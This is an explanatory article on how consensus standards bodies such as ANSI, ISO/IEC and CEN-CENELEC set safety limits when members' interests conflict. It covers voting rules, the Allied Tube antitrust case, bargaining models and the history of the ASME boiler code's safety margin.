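# How consensus standards bodies set safety thresholds when their members' interests conflict

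## How a standards committee reaches agreement on a safety limit

A consensus standard is a technical specification that a private committee writes and that manufacturers, buyers and governments may choose to use. Many exist to make parts such as nuts and bolts fit together. Some also contain safety limits, such as the pressure at which a boiler may run, the gap between the bars of a cot, or the temperature a toaster's handle may reach. Most committee members come from organisations with a stake in these limits, including manufacturers, commercial buyers, insurers, testing laboratories and government agencies, and they often want different numbers.

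In the United States, many private organisations write consensus standards, including ASTM International, which covers materials and consumer products, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), also private, accredits these organisations and approves standards they write as American National Standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards, and their members are national standards bodies. CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC do the same for Europe.

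Critics suspect that a committee whose members have conflicting interests will settle on a limit that almost every manufacturer already meets, regardless of the evidence of harm. Defenders answer that the people who build a product know how it fails, and that firms comply with limits they helped write. Which side is right depends partly on the committee's procedures, which are more detailed, and in places less strict, than either side tends to assume.

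### What a limit consists of

A safety threshold separates what a standard accepts from what it rejects, and it has three parts: a number, a test method and a scope. Suppose a rule says that no surface a child can reach on a portable electric heater may exceed 75°C. The number means little until the committee has decided where the tester puts the probe, how long the heater runs first, and how warm the room is. A heater that would fail after an hour can pass if the tester reads the probe after ten minutes, even though the limit is still 75°C. If the committee exempts heaters above a certain wattage, the limit doesn't protect people who buy those heaters. A member who loses the argument over the number can therefore seek a similar result by arguing over the test method or scope.

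A limit on a heater's surface temperature combines two judgements. The first is how much harm occurs at each temperature, which depends on how badly skin burns after a given time in contact with a surface at 65, 75 or 85°C, and on how often children touch heaters. Burns specialists and injury records can largely answer that. The second is how much harm is acceptable, given what a cooler heater costs and how well it warms a room. Neither burns specialists nor heater engineers have special authority on that question. The published figure doesn't separate the two judgements, so a reader who sees "75°C" cannot tell how much of it reflects medical evidence and how much reflects the cost of a better grille.

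The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) draws a related distinction in Circular A-119. It advises federal agencies that standards for terminology, units or test methods, when mainly empirical, will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards resting on "factors that are less objective". A limit on heater temperature is based partly on empirical findings and partly on less objective factors.

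### Who counts as a consensus body

Circular A-119 also gives the standard American definition of a voluntary consensus standards body, which is an association, organisation or technical society whose process has five attributes. Openness means that interested parties can take part without discrimination and can see how the process works. Balance means meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating the decisions. Due process covers published procedures, adequate notice, time to study drafts, access to other people's objections and a fair way of resolving conflicts. The fourth attribute is an impartial appeals process for procedural complaints. The fifth is consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity, reached after the body has considered comments and objections fairly and openly.

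The international definition of consensus puts more weight on who still objects at the end. The joint ISO/IEC directives (2026) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on a matter of substance from any significant group among those affected, reached through a process that seeks to consider every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders alone judge whether it exists. If a member declares sustained opposition, the leaders first decide whether a significant group shares it. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, and the directives state that sustained opposition is not a right of veto.

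Committees need a separate rule on balance because open membership favours those who can afford to take part. ANSI's rulebook, the *Essential Requirements*, divides the voting members of each committee, called the consensus body, into interest categories. Accredited organisations must consider at least three: producer, user and general interest. They may add others, such as insurance, labour, consumers or regulators, but may not invent a category to get round the balance requirement. According to ANSI (2025), the historical test for safety standards is that no single interest category makes up more than one-third of the consensus body, while for other standards it is only that no category holds a majority. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that the 2025 edition remains in effect unchanged.

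Individual organisations copy the cap into their own rules. AARST, which writes standards for radon in buildings, says in its *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026) that no interest group "should" exceed one-third of a standards committee. The word "should" does not make the cap an absolute limit. ANSI's text requires an unbalanced committee with no approved alternative formula to reach out to the missing interests, but does not, in that passage, forbid it to continue. Nobody tests for dominance by one interest unless an affected party claims in writing that it has occurred.

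### From proposal to revision

Suppose a hospital's burns unit wants the heater limit cut from 85°C to 75°C, and an ANSI-accredited organisation owns the existing standard. The organisation would normally announce the project in *Standards Action*, ANSI's bulletin, and take comments for 30 days. If a commenter claims that the work duplicates or conflicts with another American standard, the organisation must arrange a meeting with the relevant parties within 90 days of the comment deadline, though the outcome is not binding on the organisation.

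A task group, usually a few committee members willing to do the work, then writes a draft. Much of the negotiation happens at this stage, because the group chooses the test method as well as the limit. The draft goes to the consensus body for a ballot and to the public for comment, and the two may run at the same time.

If a member votes against the draft or someone from the public objects to it, and they give reasons that relate to the proposal, the organisation must try to resolve the objection and tell the objector in writing what it did and why. If the objection remains unresolved, the organisation reports it and the attempt to resolve it to the whole consensus body, and every member can then respond or change their vote. One engineer who shows that the probe gives false readings on curved grilles can therefore, at least in principle, persuade the committee to change its mind. The organisation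 must put any substantive change to the text out for public comment again, so a late compromise on the limit delays the standard by months.

A party that still objects may appeal on procedural grounds, first to the organisation and then, in most cases, to ANSI. Under ANSI's rules, these grounds include whether a technical issue received due process, but an appellant who got a full hearing and lost has no right to have somebody else decide whether 75 was the correct figure. An organisation may also choose to hear technical appeals.

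ANSI's Board of Standards Review then reviews the record of any standard with unresolved objections. It checks that the organisation followed its accredited procedures, achieved consensus, tried to resolve objections and completed any appeals. The board must also refuse a standard that is contrary to the public interest, contains unfair provisions or is unsuitable for national use. The public interest is the only ground on which a reviewer might reject a limit for being too weak, and ANSI does not define it in terms of any level of harm. Some organisations with long records, called Audited Designators, skip the board and approve their own standards, subject to audits.

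A safety limit can be changed or withdrawn after it is approved. The organisation must normally revise or reaffirm the standard within five years or obtain an extension, and under this ordinary schedule approval lapses automatically after ten years. ANSI allows a slower cycle for mature standards, but not for those that concern safety or health. Between revisions, an affected party may ask for a standard to be withdrawn. The party must pay a filing fee, which ANSI may waive for hardship, and must show that the standard has harmed or will harm it.

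The international route has more formal stages. The committee circulates drafts, each for eight to sixteen weeks, until the chair finds consensus or the committee drops or defers the project. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote is enough to move on. All national bodies then vote on an enquiry draft over twelve weeks and, if the text has changed, on a final draft over six weeks. A committee that cannot agree in time may publish a Technical Specification, a document for subjects still under development. *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) gave 5 October 2026 as the date this new edition would replace the older directives and their supplements.

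### Counting the votes

ANSI lets each organisation set its own voting threshold. In ANSI's example of an acceptable threshold, a majority of the consensus body must return a ballot, counting abstentions, and at least two-thirds of those voting must approve, not counting abstentions.

ISO and IEC approve a draft standard only if it passes two tests. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members, the national bodies that have signed up to participate actively in that committee, must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, including those of other national bodies, may be negative. The count excludes abstentions and negative votes submitted without technical comments.

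The European rules weigh countries by size. For a European standard, CEN-CENELEC (2026) require the following:

- In CEN, at least 55 per cent of the votes cast must be in favour, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting.
- In CENELEC, a simple majority of the votes cast must be in favour, and so must at least 71 per cent of the weighted votes.

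Abstentions do not count in either. For standards that the European Commission has requested, officials count the votes twice, once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members only, mainly the national bodies of EU countries. A draft that passes the Blue-type count is adopted even if it fails the full count. If it passes the full count but fails the Blue-type count, the technical board discusses it and, if the board cannot agree, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* traces this separate treatment to a 2022 EU regulation.

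In the heater example, the consensus body has eight producers, eight users and eight general interest members, so each category holds one-third of the 24 seats, the most ANSI allows. If all eight producers vote against the 75°C limit and the other sixteen members vote for it, the limit passes with exactly two-thirds of the vote.

If one of the sixteen abstains, or misses the ballot because nobody is paying her to read it, the count becomes 15 in favour out of 23, or 65.2 per cent. That is short of two-thirds, so the limit fails and the old 85°C limit, the fallback when the committee agrees on nothing, still applies. The one-third cap therefore stops a united industry from blocking a limit alone only if everyone on the other side votes in favour. But if a single producer defected, the limit would pass with 16 out of 23. In practice, a committee chair who expects a close vote will often look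 for a figure that a few producers will accept, which is one way a voting rule may weaken a limit before anyone votes.

The same sixteen-to-eight split gives different results elsewhere. In this case, each vote belongs to a country rather than a firm or hospital, and all 24 countries are participating members (P-members).

| Rule | What the draft needs | Result at 16 for, 8 against |
|---|---|---|
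| ANSI's example | Majority of members return ballots; two-thirds of votes in favour | Passes, at exactly two-thirds |
| ISO/IEC | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour; no more than one-quarter of all votes against | Fails, with one-third against |
| CEN-CENELEC, for CEN | 55% of votes; 65% of the voting countries' population | Passes on votes; depends on which countries they are |
| CEN-CENELEC, for CENELEC | Simple majority; 71% of weighted votes | Passes on votes; depends on which countries they are |

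When only P-members vote, as here, the one-quarter limit on negative votes is the stricter test, so the draft needs 75 per cent in favour, or eighteen votes to six. It can still pass with sixteen in favour if three of the eight opponents fail to give technical reasons. Their votes are then excluded, and the count becomes sixteen to five, with 23.8 per cent against. Under CEN's rules, if the 24 countries hold 480 million people, the draft fails when the sixteen in favour hold 300 million of them, or 62.5 per cent, but passes when they hold 320 million.

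Losing a vote has heavier consequences in Europe than in the United States. From the start of a European project, national standards bodies accept a "standstill", which bars them, with limited exceptions, from publishing a new national standard that departs from the work in progress. A member that meets an urgent safety problem under an existing European standard can ask for a fast amendment. Once a standard has passed the full count, or both counts where there are two, every national body must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. CEN-CENELEC consider a national standard inconsistent with the European one if it adds requirements within the same scope. If a country's standard sets a limit of 70°C and its delegates are outvoted by a majority for 80°C, the country must therefore withdraw its standard and adopt the European one.

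### Who pays to be there

Committees generally do not pay their members, whose employers or sponsors cover their time and travel. Under ANSI's rules, an organisation therefore typically classifies members, including consultants, by the business interests of whoever employs or sponsors them. Members must disclose outside funding so that the organisation can check the classification. If a heater company pays for a professor to attend, for example, the professor should not be classified as a general interest member.

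ANSI forbids "undue financial barriers" and does not let organisations reserve votes for their own paying members. OMB tells federal agencies choosing among standards to consider whether fees and modes of participation keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public. Neither provision covers participants' travel expenses. A heater manufacturer facing a redesign can easily justify sending an engineer to every meeting for three years. Millions of families would benefit from a cooler grille, but each would gain very little on average, and most will never hear that the committee exists. This is a problem of concentrated costs and scattered benefits, and a cap on seats does not solve it if nobody fills the seats meant for users. Government staff can fill part of the gap, and OMB encourages agencies to participate fully in standards committees, including by voting.

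### How a private limit acquires force

A voluntary standard binds nobody by itself, but it can become hard to avoid in several ways. The most direct is incorporation by reference, in which a law or regulation makes a private standard binding by citing it without reprinting the text. For example, an agency that wants a heater rule can write one sentence requiring compliance with a specific edition of a standard.

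In the United States, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 turned an existing administrative preference for voluntary consensus standards into law. Section 12(d) requires federal agencies to use these standards instead of government-written ones, unless that would be inconsistent with law or otherwise impractical. An agency that uses a government-written standard must send the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) a report explaining why. The exception is broad, because OMB counts a standard as impractical if it would be inadequate or ineffectual for the agency's purposes, and lists the level of protection for public health and safety among the things an agency should weigh. An agency that thinks 85°C is too hot can say so and write its own limit, but it loses the convenience of a finished text and the support of everyone who agreed to it.

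Standards organisations hold copyright in their texts and many sell copies, so when a regulation incorporates a standard, citizens may have to pay to read part of the law. Federal rules require incorporated material to be "reasonably available" to those it affects, and since 2014 agencies have had to summarise the material in their rulemaking documents and explain how people can get it. Many organisations now post read-only versions. A regulation that cites one edition of a standard also does not change when the committee publishes the next, so OMB tells agencies to review such rules to keep them current.

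Purchasing can also give a limit force. The 1995 act covers procurement as well as regulation, so the federal government can require its suppliers to meet a limit without regulating the general market. Private buyers do the same in their contracts. Insurers may charge more to cover a building or product that doesn't meet the accepted standard, or refuse to cover it. When an injured person sues, American courts commonly admit a published standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. Compliance is not usually a complete defence for a manufacturer, but departing from the standard is hard to explain to a jury. In the EU, a product that follows certain standards is presumed to conform to the law's essential requirements (European Union, 2012).

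### Packing the room: Allied Tube

A vote on a standard is therefore worth money, as the United States Supreme Court found in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). The case concerned the NFPA's National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopted into law with little or no change. The code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head made PVC plastic conduit and proposed that the 1981 edition approve it too. One of the NFPA's professional panels agreed, and the proposal went to the annual meeting, where the NFPA's members could vote on it.

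Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel interests and agreed to fill the meeting with new NFPA members who would vote against the proposal. Together they recruited 230 people. Allied alone signed up 155, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel group spent over $100,000 on memberships, registration and attendance. Its organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. None of the recruits argued against the proposal on its merits, though they could have pointed out that burning PVC gives off toxic fumes. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

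Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board of directors. The board rejected the appeal because it found that the steel group had circumvented the association's rules without violating them. Everyone who voted had joined properly and paid the fee. They were able to join because of the association's openness, the first attribute on OMB's list. The expert panel's approval had no effect once the question went to a floor vote open to anyone who paid to join.

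A jury found Allied liable under antitrust law and awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, to be trebled, for sales lost because of the code's effect in the market, not counting losses from governments adopting it. Allied argued that it had in effect been lobbying legislatures, which American law protects even when competitors do it together. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. It held that a firm does not have a lobbyist's immunity for a standard's effect in the market when it has an economic interest and exercises decision-making power inside a private association of market participants.

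That gives a competitor whose product lost out much stronger grounds to sue than it gives the parents of a burned child, who never sold conduit or heaters. The judgment also did not change the result of the NFPA's vote.

Congress later protected standards organisations from "per se" antitrust liability, which condemns an agreement without any inquiry into its effects. The protection, in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, applies when they are developing standards. To qualify, an organisation must use procedures that incorporate openness, balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, the same five attributes as in Circular A-119. Contreras (2019) describes a dispute over which organisations qualify. NSS Labs, which tested security software, had sued AMTSO, which sets standards for such tests, and AMTSO asked the court to dismiss the per se claims under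 the act. In June 2019 the Department of Justice intervened to oppose dismissal. It argued that whether AMTSO qualified as a standards organisation was a question of fact, citing NSS's allegations about AMTSO's membership.

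## What bargaining theory predicts when members disagree

The steel companies in *Allied Tube* won the vote by changing who voted. On most committees the membership stays much the same from draft to draft, and the result depends on what the members want, how many of them must agree, and what applies if they don't. A simple model of this situation from political science treats a policy as a point on a line and assumes that each voter likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite point.

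### Nine members and one number

Suppose nine members are choosing the maximum amount of a toxic additive in plastic toys, in parts per million (ppm). A children's hospital and a consumer group want 100, a toxicologist 150, a testing laboratory 200, a retailer 250 and an insurer 300. Three manufacturers want 400, 500 and 800. Each member judges a limit by its distance from the member's own figure, so the retailer would be equally unhappy with 200 and 300. The manufacturers hold one-third of the seats, as in the heater example.

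If anyone may propose a figure and a simple majority decides, the committee settles at 250, the middle preference. The retailer and the four stricter members would vote down anything higher, and the retailer and the four more lenient members would vote down anything lower. The result would be the same if the manufacturer that wants 800 wanted 260 instead.

Standards committees usually vote on a single draft, require more than a bare majority to pass it, and keep the status quo if it fails. Suppose the existing limit is 400 and a new one needs six votes. Five members would vote for 200, but the sixth vote has to come from the insurer, which prefers 300 and so considers 200 no better than 400. The strictest limit that can pass is just above 200. If the existing limit is 800, it is 500 away from the insurer's preferred limit, so the insurer will support any stricter limit and the hospital can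 get six votes for whatever it asks for.

Under a unanimity rule, the fallback stays in place whether it is 400 or 800, because one manufacturer already has its preferred limit and vetoes any change. At 400 this is the manufacturer that wants 400, and at 800 it is the most lenient one. The table gives the strictest limit that can pass under each rule.

| Votes needed, out of nine | Existing limit is 400 | Existing limit is 800 |
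|---|---|---|
| Five | Just above 100 | Any above zero |
| Six | Just above 200 | Any above zero |
| Seven | None, so 400 stays | Any above zero |
| Eight | None, so 400 stays | Just above 200 |
| Nine | None, so 400 stays | None, so 800 stays |

The manufacturer that wants 800 ppm can keep the limit there only if all nine members must agree. The fallback matters as much as the voting rule. Requiring eight votes when the fallback is 800 ppm can produce the same limit as requiring six votes when the fallback is 400 ppm. Even under unanimity, the least willing member may have to compromise. If there were no standard and toys contained 1,200 ppm, the manufacturer that wants 800 ppm would accept any limit above 400 ppm.

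A committee can fall in the table's bottom row even without a unanimity rule. Its rules may require only a two-thirds majority, but if the chair won't call a vote while anyone still objects, every member has a veto. The suspicion that consensus produces lowest-common-denominator limits is therefore mostly about how committees habitually handle votes rather than about their written rules.

### Who writes the draft

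With a fallback of 400 and six votes needed, any limit between 200 and 400 can pass. If members can amend the draft by simple majority before the final ballot, the draft limit moves to 250. If a task group controls the text, a strict group can get a limit just above 200, while a group of manufacturers can propose 390 and leave the other members to choose between that and 400.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this kind of take-it-or-leave-it power in public spending. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget makes one proposal, and voters either accept it or get the fallback. When the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further lets the official win approval for a bigger budget, because rejecting the proposal would leave voters worse off. They suggested testing the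 model on Oregon's school districts, where the law let a district levy a certain sum without a vote. That sum grew by 6 per cent a year from a base related to the district's spending in 1916, so the fallback varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to current needs.

Treating a safety threshold as a single number may understate the drafter's power. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) modelled an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals, each tailored to whatever the last vote left in place. When policy has several dimensions, the agenda setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback was, even though the voters see what she is doing. Safety standards have several dimensions, because members can negotiate the test method and scope as well as the threshold. But few committee chairs can hold repeated votes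 so freely, since ANSI requires another round of public comment after each substantive change.

### When a regulator threatens to act

A regulator can change the fallback without joining the committee. If it will impose its own limit when the committee fails to agree, the manufacturers can no longer keep the limit at 800 by blocking every proposal.

However, a harsher threat does not always produce a stricter standard. Suppose the manufacturers control the draft, need the testing laboratory's vote to reach the required six, and face a limit of 50 ppm from the regulator if the vote fails. The laboratory wants 200 but prefers anything between 50 and 350 to the regulator's limit, so the manufacturers can pass a limit just under 350. If the regulator threatens 150 instead, the laboratory will accept nothing above 250. If the regulator threatens 200, the laboratory already gets the limit it wants,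 and the manufacturers cannot find six votes for anything looser. An extreme fallback therefore strengthens whoever writes the draft, which is Romer and Rosenthal's result in reverse.

Committee members also have to guess whether the regulator will carry out its threat. Suppose it is equally likely to impose a limit of 100 or leave the limit at 800. The most lenient manufacturer, which would have vetoed any change, now prefers any certain limit above 450 to the gamble. The hospital, which would gain from the rule, refuses anything above 450. A threat may therefore make producers more willing to negotiate but strict members harder to satisfy, though members who dislike risk will have more room to settle.

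### When producers can ignore the result

The nine-member example assumes that everyone follows the limit once it passes, but manufacturers can ignore a voluntary standard. Suppose the three manufacturers sell equal numbers of toys, all of which now contain 800 ppm, and the committee adopts a limit of 250. If only one manufacturer complies, the average toy still contains about 617 ppm. If the committee had adopted 500 and all three had complied, the average would have been 500.

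Whether the weaker limit protects children better depends on how harm varies with dose. If the additive does no harm below 300 ppm and serious harm above it, the 250 limit protects a third of the children and the 500 limit protects none. But if harm rises steadily with the dose, the weaker limit does more good. A committee therefore needs to know something about this relationship before it accepts a weaker limit to get wider compliance. Producers have an obvious reason to emphasise compliance in either case.

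Even under majority rule, the producers least willing to accept a threshold have influence because they can ignore the standard or take their product to a different standards organisation. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe a model by Lerner and Tirole in which a seller chooses the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade customers. Incorporation by reference removes both options where the law applies, and retailers and insurers can do the same by insisting on one particular standard. Incorporation also makes the vote matter more, so the same producers are likely to fight harder over the threshold.

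### When a strict limit hurts someone else

Producers sometimes want a strict limit because their rivals would have to spend more to meet it. Suppose the manufacturer that wanted 400 ppm develops a process that meets a limit of 150 ppm for an extra 10 cents a toy, while its rivals would have to spend 60 cents. If the limit becomes 150 ppm and the price of toys rises by 40 cents, the manufacturer earns 30 cents more on each toy and its rivals earn 20 cents less. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, credit Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) with the first formal model of it.

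Most early theory dealt with costs that rise with output, such as wages. Hviid and Olczak looked at fixed costs, which matter for standards because of testing. A $200,000 certification test adds 20 cents per toy for a firm that sells a million toys and $10 per toy for a firm that sells 20,000.

In the nine-member committee, the leading manufacturer's preferred limit falls from 400 ppm to 150. With a fallback of 400 and six votes needed, the retailer replaces the insurer as the deciding vote, and the strictest limit that can pass falls from just above 200 to just above 100. A split among producers can therefore help a strict limit pass more than adding another consumer representative would. But the leading firm will want strict limits where its rivals are weak, which may not be where children are at risk. If the additive is harmless below 300 ppm, a limit of 110 only raises prices and removes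 competitors.

### What only the producers know

Members form their preferences from evidence, and producers hold much of it, such as how many complaints they have received and what a cleaner process would cost. Suppose the manufacturers use inflated cost estimates to persuade the insurer that 350 is a more sensible limit than 300. With a fallback of 400, the strictest limit that can pass rises from just above 200 to just above 300. That is twice the shift in the insurer's preferred figure, because the insurer also accepts less deviation from that figure in either direction.

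The other members can discount what producers tell them, but they may then discount true warnings as well. One way to separate real objections from tactical ones is to see what members will give up to press them, which on a standards committee is usually time.

### Holding out

Farrell and Simcoe cite the IEC's annual report for 1991, which put the average time to develop a standard at 87 months. Their model treats much of such delay as a war of attrition, a contest that ends when one side gives up.

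In Farrell and Simcoe's model, two firms each propose a design whose quality only the proposer knows. Both prefer either design to having no standard. They cannot pay each other or compromise, so each holds out until one concedes. The winner then receives W times the quality of the chosen design, and the loser receives L times that quality. Farrell and Simcoe measure vested interest as v = (W − L)/L, the proportion by which the winner's payoff exceeds the loser's.

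A firm with a better design gains more from winning, so it waits longer before conceding. In the model's symmetric equilibrium the better design therefore wins, but only after a delay. Suppose quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, both firms discount the future at a rate r of 10 per cent a year, and winning is worth twice as much as losing, so v = 1. The model's general formula gives a firm whose design has quality q a waiting time of −(v/r) ln(1 − q²) years, which is 2.9 years for a quality of 0.5 and 6.7 years for 0.7. If winning were worth only one and a half times as much as losing, both waits would halve. The deadlock lasts longest when both designs are good, even though choosing the worse one would then do little damage.

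Farrell and Simcoe show that a neutral participant who doesn't know which design is better can improve the outcome by waiting a while and then picking one at random. With the numbers above and v = 1, the best time to pick is after about fourteen months, when any firm whose design is worth less than one-third has conceded. User members who hold the deciding votes can play this role, as can a government agency that is ready to decide by a certain date but will defer to an earlier agreement. More frequent meetings would probably not help much, because the delay comes from firms waiting for each other to concede.

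### Eight months of delay on the internet

In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe tested whether vested interest slows committees down. He studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the protocols that let computers on the internet communicate. Its working groups proceed when a chair judges that they have "rough consensus", which implies support from well over half of the active participants. The private-sector share of participants rose from roughly half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001, as the internet became a business.

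Simcoe's data covered 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest by the share of dot-com and dot-net organisations on each working group's mailing list, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Commercial groups might also take on harder technical problems, so comparing them directly with academic groups would have been misleading. Simcoe instead compared standards with documents that went through the same publication process, often in the same group, but carried no official endorsement and so gave firms little to fight over. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595.

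Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison documents. Across Simcoe's main models, the estimate ranged from 4.2 to 12.3 days. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight months of extra delay for a typical standard. The effect was larger for applications, where firms were introducing new products, than for the older protocols beneath them. Proposals with academic or non-profit authors also took three to six months longer, which Simcoe attributes to those authors having less to trade.

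One weakness is that authors could move a controversial draft onto the track that carries no endorsement, which would hide some of the conflict. Simcoe dealt with this by predicting each draft's intended track from the number of formal requirement words, such as "must" and "shall", in its first version. This method produced the 12.3-day estimate, so the main figure is probably not exaggerated. The study is good evidence that commercial conflict slows a consensus committee, but much weaker evidence on whether conflict makes the resulting standards worse. In Simcoe's model, delay can improve them.

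Compatibility standards are an imperfect guide to safety limits. Firms that disagree about a protocol still want one, because products that cannot communicate are hard to sell. A manufacturer that prefers the old safety limit has no such reason to concede, because that limit stays in force during a deadlock. If compliance with a new limit would cost it $2 million a year and sending an engineer to the committee costs $50,000, it saves money by holding out indefinitely, while the children, who are not on the committee, bear the harm from the delay.

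Compromise is easier on a safety limit than on a protocol, since a committee can choose a number between 200 and 300 ppm but cannot average two protocols. Conflict over a safety limit may therefore produce a weaker limit, whereas conflict over a protocol causes delay. A safety limit may also need inspectors to enforce it, while firms tend to follow a compatibility standard once others do. Simcoe notes that in other settings the main effect of conflict may be poor compliance, forum shopping or competing standards.

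### What to look for in real committees

If these models describe safety committees correctly, their records should contain several patterns:

- Where two-thirds can decide, at least some producers should have to change their products when a new limit takes effect. If every producer already complied on the day of the vote, the committee was probably treating each objection as a veto or was afraid that firms would ignore the standard.
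- Limits should tighten after something changes the fallback, such as a credible proposal for regulation, even when the membership and the evidence of harm stay the same.
- Producers should split when their compliance costs differ, with the firms that can comply most cheaply supporting the stricter limit or the more expensive test.
- Limits that laws, insurers or large buyers enforce should provoke longer fights before adoption and less evasion afterwards than limits that firms can ignore.
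- Limits should move when injury data or cost estimates arrive from someone other than the producers.
- Deadlock should last longest where the existing limit suits producers best, and should end soon after an outsider with the power to decide sets a date.

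## The American boiler code

The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is one of the oldest American safety standards still in use. Its first edition is dated 1914 and was published in 1915. ASME wrote it because boilers kept exploding. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, first published in 1881. Cook's *A Century as a Jurisdiction* reports 300 to 400 violent explosions a year in the early 1900s and 400 to 500 deaths from boiler accidents. In March 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people.

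### Who wanted a national code

ASME's *140 Years and Counting* recounts that Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules after the Brockton boiler explosion, and that the board published its rules in 1908. Ohio, Michigan and other states then wrote their own. A boiler that was legal in one state might be unsaleable in the next, so many manufacturers had a commercial reason to want a single code. According to ASME, Meier, the president of a boiler company, proposed one in 1911, and the committee's chairman, John Stevens, had served on the Massachusetts board. The National Board, an association of state and local boiler inspectors, lists an insurance engineer, two professors and the iron and steel trade among the committee's other members.

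Insurers had already tried to prevent boiler explosions privately. Hartford wrote construction standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' association adopted them a year later, but explosions continued.

Some manufacturers did not want a code. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes objections to limits on steam pressure, and railroad managers who wanted different inspection rules from those for stationary boilers. In 1914 John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of spreading propaganda for state control of boiler design and of trying to sabotage his company. In California, western manufacturers feared that eastern firms would take over their market. But Cook reports that the state's leading manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, and at 30 per cent lower cost, though those three years included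 a wartime boom.

By 1911 some states already had their own boiler rules. If ASME's committee had failed to agree, manufacturers would have had to follow Massachusetts's rules in Massachusetts and a growing number of others elsewhere. It would also have been hard to persuade the states with existing rules to adopt a code much weaker than Massachusetts's.

### How thick a boiler wall must be

The code's central safety threshold is the design margin, or factor of safety, the ratio of a material's strength to the stress the code allows. Before common rules existed, the margin varied between manufacturers and even between models, according to the magazine Farm Collector.

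To see how the margin works, imagine slicing a boiler drum lengthwise into two halves. The steam pushes them apart with a force equal to its pressure times the drum's diameter for every inch of length, and two strips of wall hold them together. The drum bursts when the stress in those strips reaches the strength of the steel, so:

bursting pressure = strength × thickness ÷ radius

A riveted seam is weaker than solid plate, so the designer also multiplies the strength by the seam's efficiency.

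Suppose a drum has a radius of 30 inches and must work at 100 pounds per square inch (psi). Its steel tears at 60,000 psi, and its seam is 80 per cent as strong as the plate. A margin of 5 limits the stress to 12,000 psi, so the wall must be 100 × 30 ÷ (12,000 × 0.8) = 0.3125 inches thick. When new, the drum would burst at about 500 psi. Lower margins give thinner walls:

| Design margin | Allowed stress | Wall thickness |
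|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12,000 psi | 0.313 in |
| 4 | 15,000 psi | 0.250 in |
| 3.5 | 17,143 psi | 0.219 in |

The margin has to cover whatever the formula leaves out, such as flawed steel, careless riveting and rust. If rust removes a tenth of an inch, the margin of the thickest wall in the table falls from 5 to 3.4, and that of the thinnest falls from 3.5 to 1.9. A boiler with a lower margin therefore depends more on inspection, unless the designer adds extra metal for corrosion.

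ASME set a margin of 5 for new boilers, the same as Massachusetts. California adopted the ASME code in full for new boilers from 1917, but allowed a margin of 4.5 for existing boilers with overlapping seams if they were no more than ten years old. The required margin rose with age to 5.5 after twenty years. Massachusetts required between 5 and 6 for the same kinds of boiler. Overlapping seams worried inspectors because they hid cracks, so California was accepting a lower margin on a riskier design, presumably because owners would otherwise have had to lower the pressure or scrap working boilers. California also exempted railroads and agriculture altogether. Its advisory committees included boiler users such as Standard Oil and Southern California Edison, as well as manufacturers, insurers, city officials and unions.

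### From 5 to 3.5

In a history reprinted in an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study for the federal pipeline regulator, Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder write that ASME cut the margin from 5 to 4 to save steel during the Second World War. Engineers in an online forum thread, *ASME SEC VIII Div 1 & 2 Allowable stress criteria history*, disagree about where the change came from. One cites a wartime supplement to the code, which also drew on experience with 1930s boilers that could use a margin of 4 if inspectors examined them every year. Another notes that the 1943 edition still used 5 for several materials and traces the change to a 1934 code written jointly with the American Petroleum Institute. Both could be right, since a supplement can allow a lower margin before the main text changes.

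The motive for the next cut is clearer. Most other countries based their limits on yield strength, the stress at which steel begins to stretch permanently, and did not apply ASME's margin of about 4 on tensile strength. Their designs could use thinner walls, which put users of the ASME code at a disadvantage in world markets. In 1996 ASME's committees asked the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a research group closely associated with them, whether a lower margin would be safe. The council reviewed improvements in materials, design and construction since the 1940s and recommended lowering the margin. ASME approved a margin of 3.5 for some materials in 1998, although some states and other jurisdictions were reluctant to accept it or could not do so quickly.

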